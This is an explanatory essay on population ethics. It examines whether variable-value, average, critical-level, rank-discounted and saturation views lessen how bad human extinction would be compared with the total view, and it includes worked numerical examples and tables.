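# Does the value of extra lives diminish as population grows, and does that shrink the stakes of human extinction?

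## Why would the size of the future make extinction worse?

Population ethics is the branch of moral philosophy that deals with choices affecting how many people will ever live. One practical question is how bad human extinction would be. Extinction would kill everyone alive and prevent all the lives that might have followed. Many philosophers who put preventing extinction ahead of other causes, including some who worry most about artificial intelligence (AI), think the second loss is far larger because so many people could still be born. That reasoning assumes that each extra good life adds as much value as the last. Since the 1980s, Thomas Hurka, Yew-Kwang Ng and others have examined views on which extra lives add less and less value.

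Welfare is how well a life goes for the one who lives it. Philosophers represent it as a number, with zero for a life neither worth living nor worth avoiding. A population axiology is a theory that ranks outcomes as better or worse when they differ in who exists and how many people exist. As Greaves points out in *Population axiology*, an outcome in this sense covers the whole history of the world, so the long dead and the not yet born count alongside the living. The simplest such theory is the total view, or totalism, which says that an outcome is better the more total welfare it contains. Total welfare is the number of people multiplied by their average welfare.

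Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, give an example that shows how the number of new lives can come to outweigh gains to existing people. Suppose ten billion people exist, each with welfare 1. Raising all of them to welfare 2 adds ten billion units. Creating *n* new people with welfare 1.5 adds 1.5*n* units, so on the total view it is the better option once *n* passes about 6.7 billion, and its advantage grows without limit as *n* increases. On any additive view, meaning any view on which each life contributes a fixed amount whatever other lives exist, the difference the new people make grows in proportion to their number. That difference can be a loss. On a critical-level view, a life's value is its welfare minus a fixed level, so the new lives would make the outcome worse if that level were above 1.5.

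Our choices can only change the probability of extinction, so the argument also needs a rule for risk. The usual rule is expected value, which multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds the results. If each life saved adds the same value, a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving 5,000 lives counts the same as saving five for certain.

### Parfit's three outcomes

Most later writers start from a comparison that the British philosopher Derek Parfit made near the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He asks whether the difference is greater between peace and a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, or between that war and one that kills everyone. If only people alive now count, the first difference is far greater. In a world of eight billion people, it is 7.92 billion deaths, while the second is 80 million.

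Parfit thought the second gap was much greater. Civilisation is a few thousand years old, and the Earth should stay habitable for about another billion years. If some people survive, nearly all of human history may still lie ahead, but extinction would prevent it. Parfit expected classical utilitarians to agree with him because of the total happiness that would be lost. He expected others, who care little about that total, to agree because the sciences, the arts and moral progress might have gone much further. The utilitarian reason depends almost entirely on how many people there would be, though the other reason doesn't obviously depend on that.

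The comparison also depends on the population eventually returning to its earlier size, which the economists Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden dispute in a 2025 chapter on standard population models. In most of those models, a disaster that destroys people and capital in equal proportion leaves wages and fertility unchanged, so the population stays smaller permanently. A war that destroyed 99% of both would then prevent 99% of future lives, and Parfit's second gap, between that war and extinction, would shrink to the remaining 1%.

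### How many lives are at stake

Suppose the population does recover. The simplest estimate of how many people are still to come assumes that Earth stays habitable for another billion years, with ten billion people alive at a time, each living for a century. That is ten million centuries with ten billion lives in each, or 10¹⁷ lives. Tarsney and Thomas use this figure for a humanity that stays on Earth at its present size for as long as it can.

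Other estimates make different assumptions about how long the future lasts, where its inhabitants live, or what kind of minds they have. *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) takes six scenarios from work by Toby Newberry. "Digital life" means conscious beings that run on computers.

| Scenario | Centuries | Lives per century | Future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth, lifespan of a typical mammal species | 10⁴ | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁴ |
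| Earth, digital life | 10⁴ | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁸ |
| Solar System | 10⁸ | 10¹⁹ | 10²⁷ |
| Solar System, digital life | 10⁷ | 10²³ | 10³⁰ |
| Milky Way | 10¹¹ | 10²⁵ | 10³⁶ |
| Milky Way, digital life | 10¹¹ | 10³⁴ | 10⁴⁵ |

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an even higher estimate in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). He calculated that at least 10⁵² lives of ordinary length could exist if civilisation spreads through the reachable universe and most minds run on computers.

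The 10¹⁷ figure requires only that people go on living roughly as they do now for an extremely long time, while the 10⁵² figure requires interstellar travel, machine consciousness, and a civilisation that chooses to use its resources to make minds. But the speculative scenarios dominate an expected-value calculation. Greaves and MacAskill note that a 0.01% credence in biological humans filling the Milky Way adds 10³² lives to the expected total, whereas a 50% chance that there will be no future people only halves it. Their main estimate is 10²⁴ expected lives, which they regard as conservative. Since that figure depends on small credences in space settlement or digital minds, they also run the argument on a low estimate of 10¹⁸ and on a restricted estimate of 10¹⁴, which gives no credence to either.

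In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, the philosopher Toby Ord splits the question into two factors: how many more centuries there will be, and how much better the average one will be than ours. He thinks each factor could be a billion or more. To persuade people, he would rely on duration alone because it is less disputed.

Reducing extinction risk by one millionth of one percentage point, or one chance in a hundred million, would be worth a million lives on the restricted estimate and a billion with 10¹⁷ future lives. On the main estimate it would be worth 10¹⁶ lives, which is about a million times the number of people now alive, and hardly any benefit to present people could be that large.

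Greaves and MacAskill argue for strong longtermism, the thesis that effects on the far future (everything beyond roughly the next hundred years) are the most important feature of what we do today. Their benchmark for spending is insecticide-treated mosquito nets, which save about 0.025 lives per $100. On their main estimate, $100 yields 300,000 future lives if spent on asteroid detection, 200 million if spent on pandemic preparedness and a trillion if spent on reducing AI risk.

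On the restricted estimate of 10¹⁴ future lives, the same $100 yields 0.00003 lives for asteroid detection, 0.02 for pandemic spending and 100 for AI work. Asteroid detection then does far worse than the nets, pandemic spending does slightly worse, and only AI work does better. The AI figure is also the least well supported of the three. Greaves and MacAskill concede that they have no hard quantitative evidence for it; they assume at least a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe as bad as extinction this century, and that $1 billion would avert 1% of such cases. Scaling their numbers to the Earthbound estimate of 10¹⁷ lives gives about 20 lives per $100 for pandemics, well above the nets, and 0.03 for asteroids, roughly level with them.

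### The price of the total view

The total view, whose arithmetic makes extinction so bad, also implies what Parfit named the Repugnant Conclusion, that for any population of excellent lives, a large enough population of lives barely worth living is better. Suppose ten billion people have excellent lives, at welfare 100 each, for a total of one trillion. A population of more than a trillion people whose lives are barely worth living, at welfare 1 each, has more total welfare, so it is better on the total view.

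Parfit found this very hard to accept and took it as a strong reason to look for another theory. A defender might answer that nobody will ever face such a choice, since a vast, drab population would never be the way to get the most welfare from real resources. Parfit replied that this is only a technical obstacle. We can imagine a great many lives barely worth living, so the case is a fair test of the principle.

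Most people who make the argument about extinction expect future lives to be good, and the argument doesn't require lives that are barely worth living, as the Repugnant Conclusion does. But both rely on the claim that enough extra lives can outweigh any loss to a fixed group. Anyone who rejects the total view to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion therefore has to check how that affects the argument about extinction, and the answer differs between variable-value, average and critical-level views.

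### An objection that grants the total view

In *High risk, low reward* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad accepts totalism for the sake of argument but questions estimates of how much value reducing extinction risk would add. Thorstad starts from a model of Ord's, which assumes that every century of human existence has the same value, *v*, that every century carries the same risk of extinction, *r*, and that extinction ends all value permanently.

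The expected value of the future is then *v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + …, which sums to *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. That is four centuries' worth of value if the risk is 20% per century, and 999 centuries' worth if it is 0.1%.

Suppose people today can cut this century's risk by a fraction *f*, and can do nothing about later centuries. The chance of getting through this century rises by *fr*. Getting through is worth this century plus the expected future after it, *v* + *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, which simplifies to *v*/*r*. Multiply the two and the risk cancels:

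gain = *fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*

If *r* is 20% and *f* is 10%, risk falls from 20% to 18%. This raises the chance of survival by two percentage points, and survival is worth five centuries, so the gain is 0.1 century. If *r* is only 2%, the same proportional cut adds 0.2 percentage points, but survival is worth fifty centuries, so the gain is again 0.1 century. The gains are equal because a higher risk makes the cut larger in percentage points but reduces the value of survival by the same factor. Even eliminating this century's risk would gain only one century.

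At ten billion lives a century, a constant 20% risk of extinction per century leaves an expected future of just forty billion lives, far fewer than 10¹⁷. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, attributes the discrepancy partly to confusing the risk in a single century with cumulative risk, the risk over all ten million centuries together. A one-in-a-hundred-million chance of securing the whole billion-year future is a change in cumulative risk. For humanity to have even that small a chance of lasting so long, the risk in each century has to stay below about two in a million. Present people have some influence over the risk in their own century and very little over the risk in later ones. If they cut this century's risk by one in a hundred million and later centuries stay at 20%, the expected gain is about 500 lives, compared with the billion obtained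 by multiplying one in a hundred million by 10¹⁷.

Some obvious changes to the model don't increase the gain much. If people could lower risk by 10% in every century, forever, the gain with *r* at 20% would still be only five-ninths of the present century's value. Letting value grow from century to century can increase the gain more. The original 10% cut, in this century's risk alone, is then worth 0.5 of the present century's value if growth is linear, 4.5 times that value if it is quadratic and 60.5 times if it is cubic, the rate one might expect from settlers spreading through space in all directions. The cubic figure isn't trivial, but cubic growth would have to begin soon, and Thorstad points out that demographers project a shrinking population.

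### The time of perils

Most of the reduction in the future's expected size comes from assuming that extinction risk stays high forever. Many people who think present risk is high don't believe this. They accept some version of an idea associated with the astronomer Carl Sagan, that a species that has just become able to destroy itself passes through a dangerous period and, if it survives, becomes much safer. Philosophers call this the time of perils hypothesis.

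Let the dangerous period last *N* centuries, counting this one, and let risk then fall to a lower level, *r*ₗ. A safe future is worth *v*(1 − *r*ₗ)/*r*ₗ, which is 9,999 centuries if later risk is 0.01%. In *High risk, low reward* the gain from cutting this century's risk becomes

*fv*[1 − (1 − *r*)ᴺ] + *fr*(1 − *r*)ᴺ⁻¹ × (value of the safe future)

The first term never exceeds one century, but the second can be very large. If the danger ends with this century, cutting the risk from 20% to 18% gains about 200 centuries, two thousand times as much as before. The table gives the gain, in centuries, for longer periods and for higher later risk.

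| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk 1% | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 2.0 | 20 | 200 |
| 2 centuries | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
| 10 centuries | 0.4 | 2.8 | 26.9 |
| 50 centuries | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

So the reply needs evidence both that the danger will pass within a few centuries and that later risk will be very low. The second is hard to meet because Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe from natural causes alone, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, at one in ten thousand (0.01%) per century. Risk from human activity therefore has to fall almost to zero to reach the right-hand column. Our species' long survival is decent evidence that natural risk is low, but there is no comparable track record for engineered pathogens or advanced AI.

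Thorstad examines three reasons to expect such a fall in risk. The first is that humanity will grow wiser, for instance by becoming more united. But some countries already contain more than 5% of the world's people, so for them unification would multiply the number of people whose interests count by at most twenty, while risk would have to fall by a factor of two thousand to go from 20% to 0.01%. The second reason comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model, in which richer societies spend ever more on safety until risk falls towards zero. The model assumes that societies allocate their resources optimally and that danger comes from consumption, whereas the risks that worry people most come from new technology. Safety research can also create risk, because a system that can deflect asteroids away from the Earth could also deflect them towards it. The third reason is space settlement,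 which would protect against a supervolcano but for many centuries would do little against a hostile AI or a pathogen that travels with the settlers.

These are good reasons to doubt that the risk is certain to fall, but weaker reasons to rule out a fall. Thorstad also deliberately sets aside the possibility that advanced AI ends the dangerous period by managing the other risks.

The hypothesis can make a difference even if it is unlikely. Someone who gives a 1% chance to a single perilous century followed by 0.01% risk, and a 99% chance to 20% risk forever, should expect the cut to gain about 2.1 centuries, some twenty times the gain under constant risk. Nearly all of that gain comes from the 1% scenario, and some philosophers distrust any calculation that depends on a small chance of an enormous benefit.

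## What do views with diminishing value say about extinction?

People work hard to save members of an endangered species because so few are left. The philosopher Thomas Hurka applied the same idea to humans in *Value and population size* (1983). On his view, an extra good life adds a lot of value when there are few people and much less when there are already many.

Philosophers call views of this kind variable-value views. Extra lives add less and less as the population grows, and their combined contribution has a ceiling. The standard form is

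value = average welfare × g(N)

where N is the number of people who ever live. The function g rises almost in proportion to N while N is small, then flattens out towards a maximum. As Greaves explains, this makes the view close to the total view for small populations and close to the average view, on which only average welfare matters, for large ones. It avoids the Repugnant Conclusion because of the ceiling. If everyone's welfare is 1, the outcome can never be worth more than the maximum of g, however many people there are, and some populations of excellent lives are worth more than that.

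The economist Yew-Kwang Ng worked out a version in *What should we do about future generations?* (1989). He called it Theory X′, after "Theory X", Parfit's name for the satisfactory theory he sought but never found. Theory X′ could also replace average welfare with a "representative" level that takes inequality into account. But Ng didn't endorse it. He favoured the total view for impartial comparisons, and allowed only that we may sometimes put our own interests ahead of what is impartially best.

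### A worked example

As an illustration, let g(N) = KN/(N + K), with K = 10¹². K is both the ceiling of g and the population at which g reaches half that ceiling. About 1.2 × 10¹¹ people have lived so far. Suppose they all had welfare 10, and that survival would add 10¹⁷ more people with the same welfare.

If humanity dies out now, g is about 1.07 × 10¹¹, so history is worth 1.07 × 10¹². If humanity survives, g is just under 10¹², so history is worth just under 10¹³. Survival therefore makes history about 9 times as valuable, compared with about 800,000 times on the total view.

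Suppose the odds of survival are even, and we could raise the welfare of the ten billion people alive today from 10 to 11. If extinction follows, this benefit raises the average over all of history by one twelfth, which adds about 8.9 × 10⁹. If humanity survives, the average covers 10¹⁷ lives, so the same benefit adds only about 10⁵. The expected gain is therefore about 4.5 × 10⁹. Survival is worth 8.9 × 10¹² more than extinction, so the break-even risk reduction (the cut in extinction probability worth as much as the benefit) is about 1 in 2,000. On the total view, the benefit is worth 10¹⁰ and survival is worth 10¹⁸, so the break-even reduction is 1 in 100 million.

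With 10⁵² future lives, the break-even cut drops to 1 in 10⁴³ on the total view but stays at 1 in 2,000 on the variable-value view, because g was already almost at its ceiling. For the same reason, a small credence in settling the Milky Way makes almost no difference on the variable-value view, though it dominates the expected total on the total view. The variable-value figure depends heavily on K. It is 1 in 200 if K is 10¹¹ and 1 in 2 million if K is 10¹⁵, and we can't determine which K to use from Hurka's thought about endangered species.

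Extinction is still very bad on this view. With K at 10¹², lowering the risk of extinction from 50% to 49.95% is worth as much as making everyone alive 10% better off over their whole lives.

### Hurka's own version

The calculation above treats everyone who ever lives as a single population. Hurka instead applied the formula to the people alive at each time and then added up the results, as Kalle Grill explains in *Mänsklighetens undergång ur ett befolkningsaxiologiskt perspektiv* (2015), a Swedish paper on human extinction.

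Hurka's version gives the same answer as the total view for a long future on Earth, because value diminishes only with the number of people alive at once. The estimate of 10¹⁷ lives assumes ten million centuries at today's population, so each century is worth as much as ours. Raising everyone's welfare by a tenth today is worth a tenth of a century, while survival is worth ten million centuries. Cutting extinction risk by 1 in 100 million is therefore worth as much as that welfare gain, whatever the shape of g. Hurka's version does discount extra lives in a crowded galaxy, where many more people would be alive at once.

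Hurka considered two principles. On V1, the formula above, doubling average welfare is exactly as good as doubling the time humanity lasts and always better than doubling the population, even when so few people are left that extinction is a threat. Hurka preferred V2, on which increases in average welfare also have diminishing value, because it avoids both results.

Grill thinks adding up value over time has insurmountable problems. The method requires a life to have a definite value at each moment. It also seems to imply that a population can become better when someone with a good but below-average life dies. Hurka noticed this implication and saw no way to avoid it. Most later writers instead count whole lives across all of history, and the claim that diminishing value shrinks the stakes of a long future depends on counting this way. Grill doubts that any sum of individual welfare captures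 what extinction would destroy, and thinks the survival of humanity matters in its own right.

### Average, critical-level and rank-discounted views

On the average view, the number of people doesn't matter at all. In the example from Tarsney and Thomas, no number of extra people at welfare 1.5 can bring the average up to 1.5, so raising the original ten billion from 1 to 2 is always better. Survival is good on this view only if future lives will be better than the average life so far.

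Critical-level views add up how far each life falls above or below a set level of welfare, so the stakes of extinction keep growing with the number of future lives, and a long future is a disaster if those lives fall below the level. Greaves describes a dilemma about where to set it. If the level is low, a large enough population of lives barely above it is better than any given population of excellent lives, which looks much like the Repugnant Conclusion. If the level is high, it is bad to create many people who would be glad to be alive.

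Geir Asheim and Stéphane Zuber proposed a rank-discounted view in *Escaping the repugnant conclusion* (2014). It orders lives from worst off to best off and gives each one less weight than the one before. *Rank-discounting as a resolution to a dilemma in population ethics* (2018) presents this as a middle way between letting a single worst-off person decide everything and letting sheer numbers of better-off people do so. The view approaches a critical-level view when the discount is very small and gives the worst off absolute priority when it is very steep.

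If everyone has the same welfare, the weights shrink towards zero and their sum has a ceiling, much like g. When welfare varies, the order matters, because a new life that is worse than existing ones ranks ahead of them and reduces their weight.

The table gives the break-even risk reduction for each view, using the earlier example and three levels of future welfare. Any critical level is 5. The rank-discounted view has no critical level, and on it each life counts for one trillionth less than the one before.

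| View | Future welfare 1 | Future welfare 10 | Future welfare 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 200 million |
| Critical-level | Survival is worse | 1 in 50 million | 1 in 150 million |
| Variable-value | Survival is worse | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 4,200 |
| Rank-discounted | Survival is worse | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Average | Survival is worse | Survival adds nothing | 1 in 240 |

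In the first column, 10¹⁷ people have lives worth living, and on every view except the total view it would be better if humanity died out before they were born.

### Ng's trilemma

That result conflicts with Mere Addition, the principle that adding lives worth living, with nobody else affected, never makes an outcome worse. Ng showed that keeping the principle is also costly. *No theory X in shining armour*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, reproduces the proof, which compares three populations:

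- A: one billion people, each with welfare of one billion.
- A+: the same people at the same levels, plus 10²¹ people with welfare 1.
- E: everyone in A+, but all with welfare 1.01.

Mere Addition implies that A+ is no worse than A. E contains the same people as A+, but total welfare is higher and shared equally. Under Ng's second principle, Non-Antiegalitarianism, such a change is always an improvement, so E is better than A+. E is therefore no worse than A, even though nobody in E has a life much better than barely worth living. We have to give up Mere Addition or Non-Antiegalitarianism, or accept the Repugnant Conclusion.

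Ng accepted the Repugnant Conclusion and tried to explain why it seems wrong. Most of us prefer a population of a billion people with welfare of 200 each to either one person with welfare of 100 billion or a billion billion people with welfare of 0.001 each. Yet the largest population has 5,000 times as much total welfare as the one we prefer. Ng's explanation is that the population of a billion looks like our own world, and we let numbers outweigh quality of life only when that favours a world like ours.

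Average, critical-level and variable-value views give up Mere Addition, though variable-value views keep it in some cases, mostly when the population is small. An argument by James Hudson, which Theodore Sider discusses in *Might Theory X Be a Theory of Diminishing Marginal Value?* (1991), shows why giving it up is odd. Suppose someone creates a hermit who has a decent life and never affects anyone. On both the average view and Hurka's view, whether this was wrong depends on how well the ancient Egyptians lived.

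These views can also imply the Sadistic Conclusion, that adding people with negative welfare is sometimes better than adding people with positive welfare. In the worked example, adding 10¹⁷ lives at welfare 1 lowers the value of history from 1.07 × 10¹² to 1.00 × 10¹², while adding a billion people at welfare −1 instead hardly lowers it. *Revisiting variable-value population principles* proves that a large class of such principles, given a fairly mild condition on their behaviour in the limit, can't avoid the Repugnant Conclusion without implying the Sadistic one. Asheim and Zuber make the more limited claim that rank-discounting avoids a stronger version, the Very Sadistic Conclusion.

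Sider's "geometrism" combines diminishing value with Mere Addition. It ranks people with positive welfare from best off to worst off, then divides their welfare by progressively larger numbers down the ranking. Adding a happy person always increases the sum, but the sum has a ceiling. However, geometrism violates Non-Antiegalitarianism. If Jim has welfare 100 and Bob has 20, moving 40 units from Jim to Bob makes the outcome worse, even though it makes them equal, because Jim's welfare counts for more. Sider offered geometrism only as a counterexample to Hudson's claim that every compromise between the total and average views must fail the hermit test.

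### Does suffering diminish too?

Suppose everyone has welfare −10. With K = 10¹², the formula implies that increasing the population from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁰ makes the outcome only about 0.001% worse. Almost nobody thinks that multiplying the amount of misery by a thousand makes so little difference.

The obvious fix is to apply the ceiling only to good lives and count bad lives in full. Good lives at welfare 10 can then contribute at most 10¹³ in total, while each life at −10 always subtracts 10. A future of 10¹⁷ lives is worse than no future if more than about one life in 110,000 is that bad. With 10⁵² lives, one in 10⁴⁰ is enough. Parfit had considered views with this structure and rejected them because they lead to what he called the Absurd Conclusion, that a population with a tiny proportion of wretched lives can be very good overall if it is small, but terrible if it is large enough. This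 reverses the usual argument about extinction, because a larger expected future strengthens the case against having one.

### The impossibility theorems and the 2021 statement

Ng's trilemma is one of several impossibility results. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved a series of them, each showing that no population axiology can meet all of a set of conditions that seem hard to deny. As Greaves notes, some of the theorems replace principles like Mere Addition with a ban on sadistic conclusions, so giving up Mere Addition doesn't resolve the conflict in those theorems. But every theorem includes a condition that rules out the Repugnant Conclusion or something close to it. Accepting those conclusions therefore resolves the conflict in all of them, and the total view meets all the other conditions.

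We can't tell from the theorems which condition to give up. Some philosophers question the assumption that any two outcomes can be compared. Simon Knutsson objects that most of Arrhenius's theorems assume that making happy people happier can compensate for someone else's suffering. Knutsson thinks such a trade would be immoral, so he sees no reason for a theory to allow it.

In the 2021 joint statement *What should we agree on about the repugnant conclusion?*, 29 philosophers, economists and demographers agreed that a theory isn't inadequate merely because it implies the Repugnant Conclusion, and that avoiding this conclusion should no longer be the central goal of research in population ethics. The statement doesn't endorse the Repugnant Conclusion or the total view, and they signed it for different reasons. Ng, Asheim and Zuber signed it although all three had devised theories that avoid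 the Repugnant Conclusion. The statement weakens one motive for variable-value views, but it doesn't affect Hurka's original idea that people matter more when there are few of them.

### The Saturation View

William MacAskill proposes that an extra experience adds less value if many experiences like it already exist. On this view, the size of the population doesn't matter in itself. He sets out the proposal in *The Saturation View* (2026), an April draft from the research organisation Forethought, based on work with Christian Tarsney.

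MacAskill's case for valuing variety starts from the worry that a civilisation able to copy digital minds might find the life that yields the most welfare per unit of resources and repeat it endlessly. Most theories favour this. Raising everyone in a world of varied, excellent lives to the level of the best-off person would surely be an improvement. The improved world has the same welfare levels as a world of identical copies of that person, so any theory based only on welfare levels must rank the copies above the original variety. MacAskill finds this implausible and concludes that variety has value in itself.

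The view places every possible type of experience on a landscape, with similar types close together. Each good experience adds "intensity" to its own location and those nearby, in proportion to its welfare. A function with a ceiling converts the intensity at each point into value. The value of the world is the sum of these values over the whole landscape, minus a similar sum for bad experiences.

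MacAskill's toy version has nine cells in a square, each representing a type of welfare, and intensity *x* in a cell yields value *x*/(*x* + 1). Six units of welfare placed in the middle of the top row spread evenly over the six cells of the top two rows, for a value of 3. Another 6 units in the same place raise the value to 4. Placed in the middle of the bottom row instead, they reach three new cells and raise it to 5. Adding welfare only in the middle of the top row can never bring the value above 6, while a varied world can approach 9.

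To avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, MacAskill adds that experiences barely worth having can light up only a limited part of the landscape. One defence is that some experiences, such as creative insight, have no barely pleasant form. But he also says we can adopt the restriction simply because it gives attractive results. If we adopt it for that reason, the fact that the view avoids the Repugnant Conclusion is weak evidence for the view.

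How bad extinction is depends on how full the landscape gets. MacAskill suggests that value might stay nearly proportional to welfare until there are enormous numbers of near-copies, and mentions 10³⁶ replicas as a possible halfway point to the ceiling. If so, 10¹⁷ future lives are far below the ceiling even if they are all alike, and extinction is about as bad as on the total view. A future of 10⁵² identical lives would be worth no more than about 10³⁶ lives counted at full value, a tiny fraction of its worth on the total view. If those 10⁵² lives were spread across a vast landscape, they could keep nearly all their value. So even for a future that large, the view can preserve most of the stakes, provided that the lives are varied enough.

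Readers of Forethought's newsletter raised several objections. One was that moving from the identical lives to the varied ones makes particular people worse off and nobody better off, which is hard to justify to the people who lose out. Another reader imagined a world where many people have already had blissful lives but nobody has ever eaten an M&M. Giving one person an M&M could then be better than giving bliss to any number of people whose lives are not worth living. The view does imply this, though the case might never arise in practice because it requires a region of the landscape to be almost completely full.

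A third reader asked why value should have a ceiling. A logarithm also gives diminishing returns, but it never stops rising, so a large enough population of barely good lives would still be better than a smaller population of excellent ones. MacAskill answers that the landscape to fill is limited. A fourth reader pointed out that a life can contain every kind of joy and enough pain to leave it barely worth living. Enough lives like that could fill the landscape as well as excellent lives do. The Forethought draft accepts this version of the Repugnant Conclusion, at least if the view adds up experiences rather than whole lives, and MacAskill doesn't find it repugnant.

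Distant civilisations also affect the value of our lives, though less than on Hurka's view, because only those with experiences like ours do so. In an infinite universe, however, others may already have filled the whole landscape of possible experiences. Human survival would then add no value, or only an infinitesimal amount on the version MacAskill prefers.

MacAskill thinks the strongest argument against the view is the dilemma over suffering. If bad experiences saturate, then in a world with enough suffering it can be right to add vastly more suffering of the same kind in exchange for one barely good life. He replies that any theory with a limit on how bad things can get faces a similar problem when we maximise expected value. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the universe is otherwise empty and a 50% chance that it already contains enormous suffering. One option creates a barely good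 life if the universe is empty and a trillion lives of suffering if it isn't. If the existing suffering is great enough, the trillion lives hardly lower the universe's value, so every such theory recommends this option.

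## Do these views still shrink the stakes when realistic numbers are used?

The worked example in the last section counted only the 120 billion humans who have lived so far. But average and variable-value views apply to every being whose life can go well or badly, which probably includes a great many animals. Past people, past animals and any distant civilisations make up the background population, the lives that exist whatever we choose. We can ignore these lives on the total view, because they add the same value to every option, but they matter on average and variable-value views because they affect how much each option changes the average.

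Carl Shulman sketched an argument in a 2014 blog post that even these views make a large future population very important if the background population is large enough. Tarsney and Thomas, who credit the post, later proved this for a wide range of views.

### Why a large background restores the stakes

Suppose *n* background lives have average welfare *c*, and we can add *m* lives with average welfare *x*. The new average is

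(*nc* + *mx*)/(*n* + *m*) = *c* + *m*(*x* − *c*)/(*n* + *m*)

If *n* is much larger than *m*, the last denominator is close to *n* whichever lives we add, so the average is roughly

*c* + *m*(*x* − *c*)/*n*

We can't change *c* or *n*, so the best option is the one with the largest *m*(*x* − *c*). A critical-level view with its level set at *c* ranks the options the same way, so a thousand times as many new lives count a thousand times as much.

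On variable-value views, the population factor g(N) is almost flat once the background population is large enough, so new lives matter only through their effect on average welfare, and the same ranking follows. The required size depends on g. Tarsney and Thomas derive a threshold for the average view, but no single threshold covers every variable-value view, because g can stay nearly proportional to N up to any population size we choose.

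### Counting past animals

Their lowest estimate of the background counts only wild mammals since the dinosaurs went extinct 66 million years ago. If at least 10¹¹ were alive at any time and a tenth of them died each year, at least 6.6 × 10¹⁷ have lived, more than the 10¹⁷ people who might live on Earth in the future. A similar calculation for all vertebrates over 500 million years gives 5 × 10²⁰.

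Perhaps a mouse should count for less than a human. Humans have about 2,875 times as many cortical neurons as mice, so treating every mammal as a mouse and weighting by neurons reduces the estimate to 2.3 × 10¹⁴. Also weighting by lifespan, assuming that these mammals live ten years and humans live a hundred, reduces it to 2.3 × 10¹³. Tarsney and Thomas round this down to 10¹³, which is still a thousand times the number of people alive now.

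In their 2022 preprint, Tarsney and Thomas then use the average view to compare raising ten billion present people from welfare 1 to 1.5 with reducing the risk of losing 10¹⁷ future people with welfare 2. They assume that the background lives have welfare 0 and that humanity has an even chance of survival. With no background lives, they calculate that the benefit to present people is as valuable as cutting the risk by 25 percentage points. The equivalent cut falls to about 1 in 8,000 with 10¹³ background lives, and to about 1 in 40 million with 10²⁰, which is almost exactly what the total view gives.

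The published version instead reports exchange rates of about 2, 4,001 and 20 million. These measure how much welfare each present person should give up per unit of probability when the cut in risk is very small. Dividing the half-unit gain by each rate gives the preprint's figures, so the two versions agree.

With 10¹³ background lives, though, the average view still differs greatly from the total view. When the background population is larger than the present generation but smaller than the future population, the importance of survival grows with the number of background lives and hardly at all with the number of future lives. Even with 10⁵² future people, the break-even cut would be about 1 in 8,000.

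The variable-value example from the last section behaves in much the same way. It used g(N) = KN/(N + K), so a history's value is K times its total welfare, divided by N + K. Adding background lives at welfare 0 therefore changes the ranking of options exactly as raising K by the same number would. The results below assume that K is 10¹² and that there are 10¹⁷ future lives.

| How much each past mammal counts | Effective background | Break-even risk reduction |
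|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Weighted by neurons and lifespan | 10¹³ | 1 in 22,000 |
| One-fiftieth of a human | 1.3 × 10¹⁶ | 1 in 21 million |
| As much as a human | 6.6 × 10¹⁷ | 1 in 93 million |

The total view gives 1 in 100 million. The third row uses a weight that the philosopher Shelly Kagan suggested for mice. The answer depends far more on how much a mouse counts than on K, at least while K is small. Lowering K to 10¹¹ changes the first row to 1 in 200 but the second only to about 1 in 20,000.

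Tarsney and Thomas object that such weights conflict with giving everyone's interests equal consideration. They add that past humans alone outnumber present ones by more than ten to one. That is true, but the first row of the table already includes past humans.

### Distant civilisations

A background of 10²⁰ could also come from a thousand civilisations that each last as long as ours might. The universe appears to be at least 154 times as large as the part we could ever reach, so if life arises independently in many places, over 99% of it is beyond our influence. However large our own future population is, the background population from similar civilisations would then be far larger.

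Nobody knows whether such civilisations exist. The convergence result also holds for risky choices if the background population is certain to be large. If it might be small, that possibility has a disproportionate effect on expected value, because our choices change the average much more when there are fewer other lives.

Suppose we are 99% confident that the background is 10²⁰ lives and think there is a 1% chance that it is only 10¹³. In the worked example, the break-even cut is then about 1 in 24,000, close to the 1 in 22,000 we get if we are certain of the smaller background. So even near-certainty about a large alien population doesn't bring the variable-value view close to the total view. Past animals support the argument better, because we know they existed.

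### Ignoring lives we can't affect

Many people find it absurd that the welfare of dinosaurs or aliens should affect what we do now. A defender of the average view could therefore apply it only to lives in our causal future. Tarsney and Thomas reply that this gives up the idea of making the world better, since an act can raise the average among those lives while lowering it overall.

It also puts people with the same values in conflict. In one example, Ann and Bob both want the highest average welfare among present and future people. Ann must create either one person with welfare 0 who will die before Bob chooses, or one person with welfare −1 who will live later. Bob must then create either three people with welfare 5 or one with welfare 6.

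If Ann creates the person with welfare 0, Bob ignores that life as past and creates one person with welfare 6, so the average from Ann's standpoint is 3. If she creates the person with welfare −1, that life still counts for Bob, so he creates three people with welfare 5 to raise the average, which is then 3.5. Ann therefore creates the person with welfare −1, even though both would have preferred the person with welfare 0 followed by the three with welfare 5.

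Even our causal future contains lives that most choices hardly affect. About 10¹² wild mammals will live in the next century alone. But human extinction would surely change the number of wild animals, and even if we treat all of them as background, the break-even cut in the worked example is only about 1 in 4,000. Ignoring the past and the unreachable universe still protects the variable-value view from most of the background argument, but it leads to conflicts like Ann and Bob's.

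### When the background is better off than we are

Because the background population's average welfare acts as the critical level, a large background can make human survival very bad as well as very good. Suppose there are 10²⁰ alien lives at welfare 12, and our 10¹⁷ descendants would have welfare 10. Each descendant then counts for −2. On the average view, the harm from human survival would be about 20 million times the benefit of raising everyone alive today from 10 to 11.

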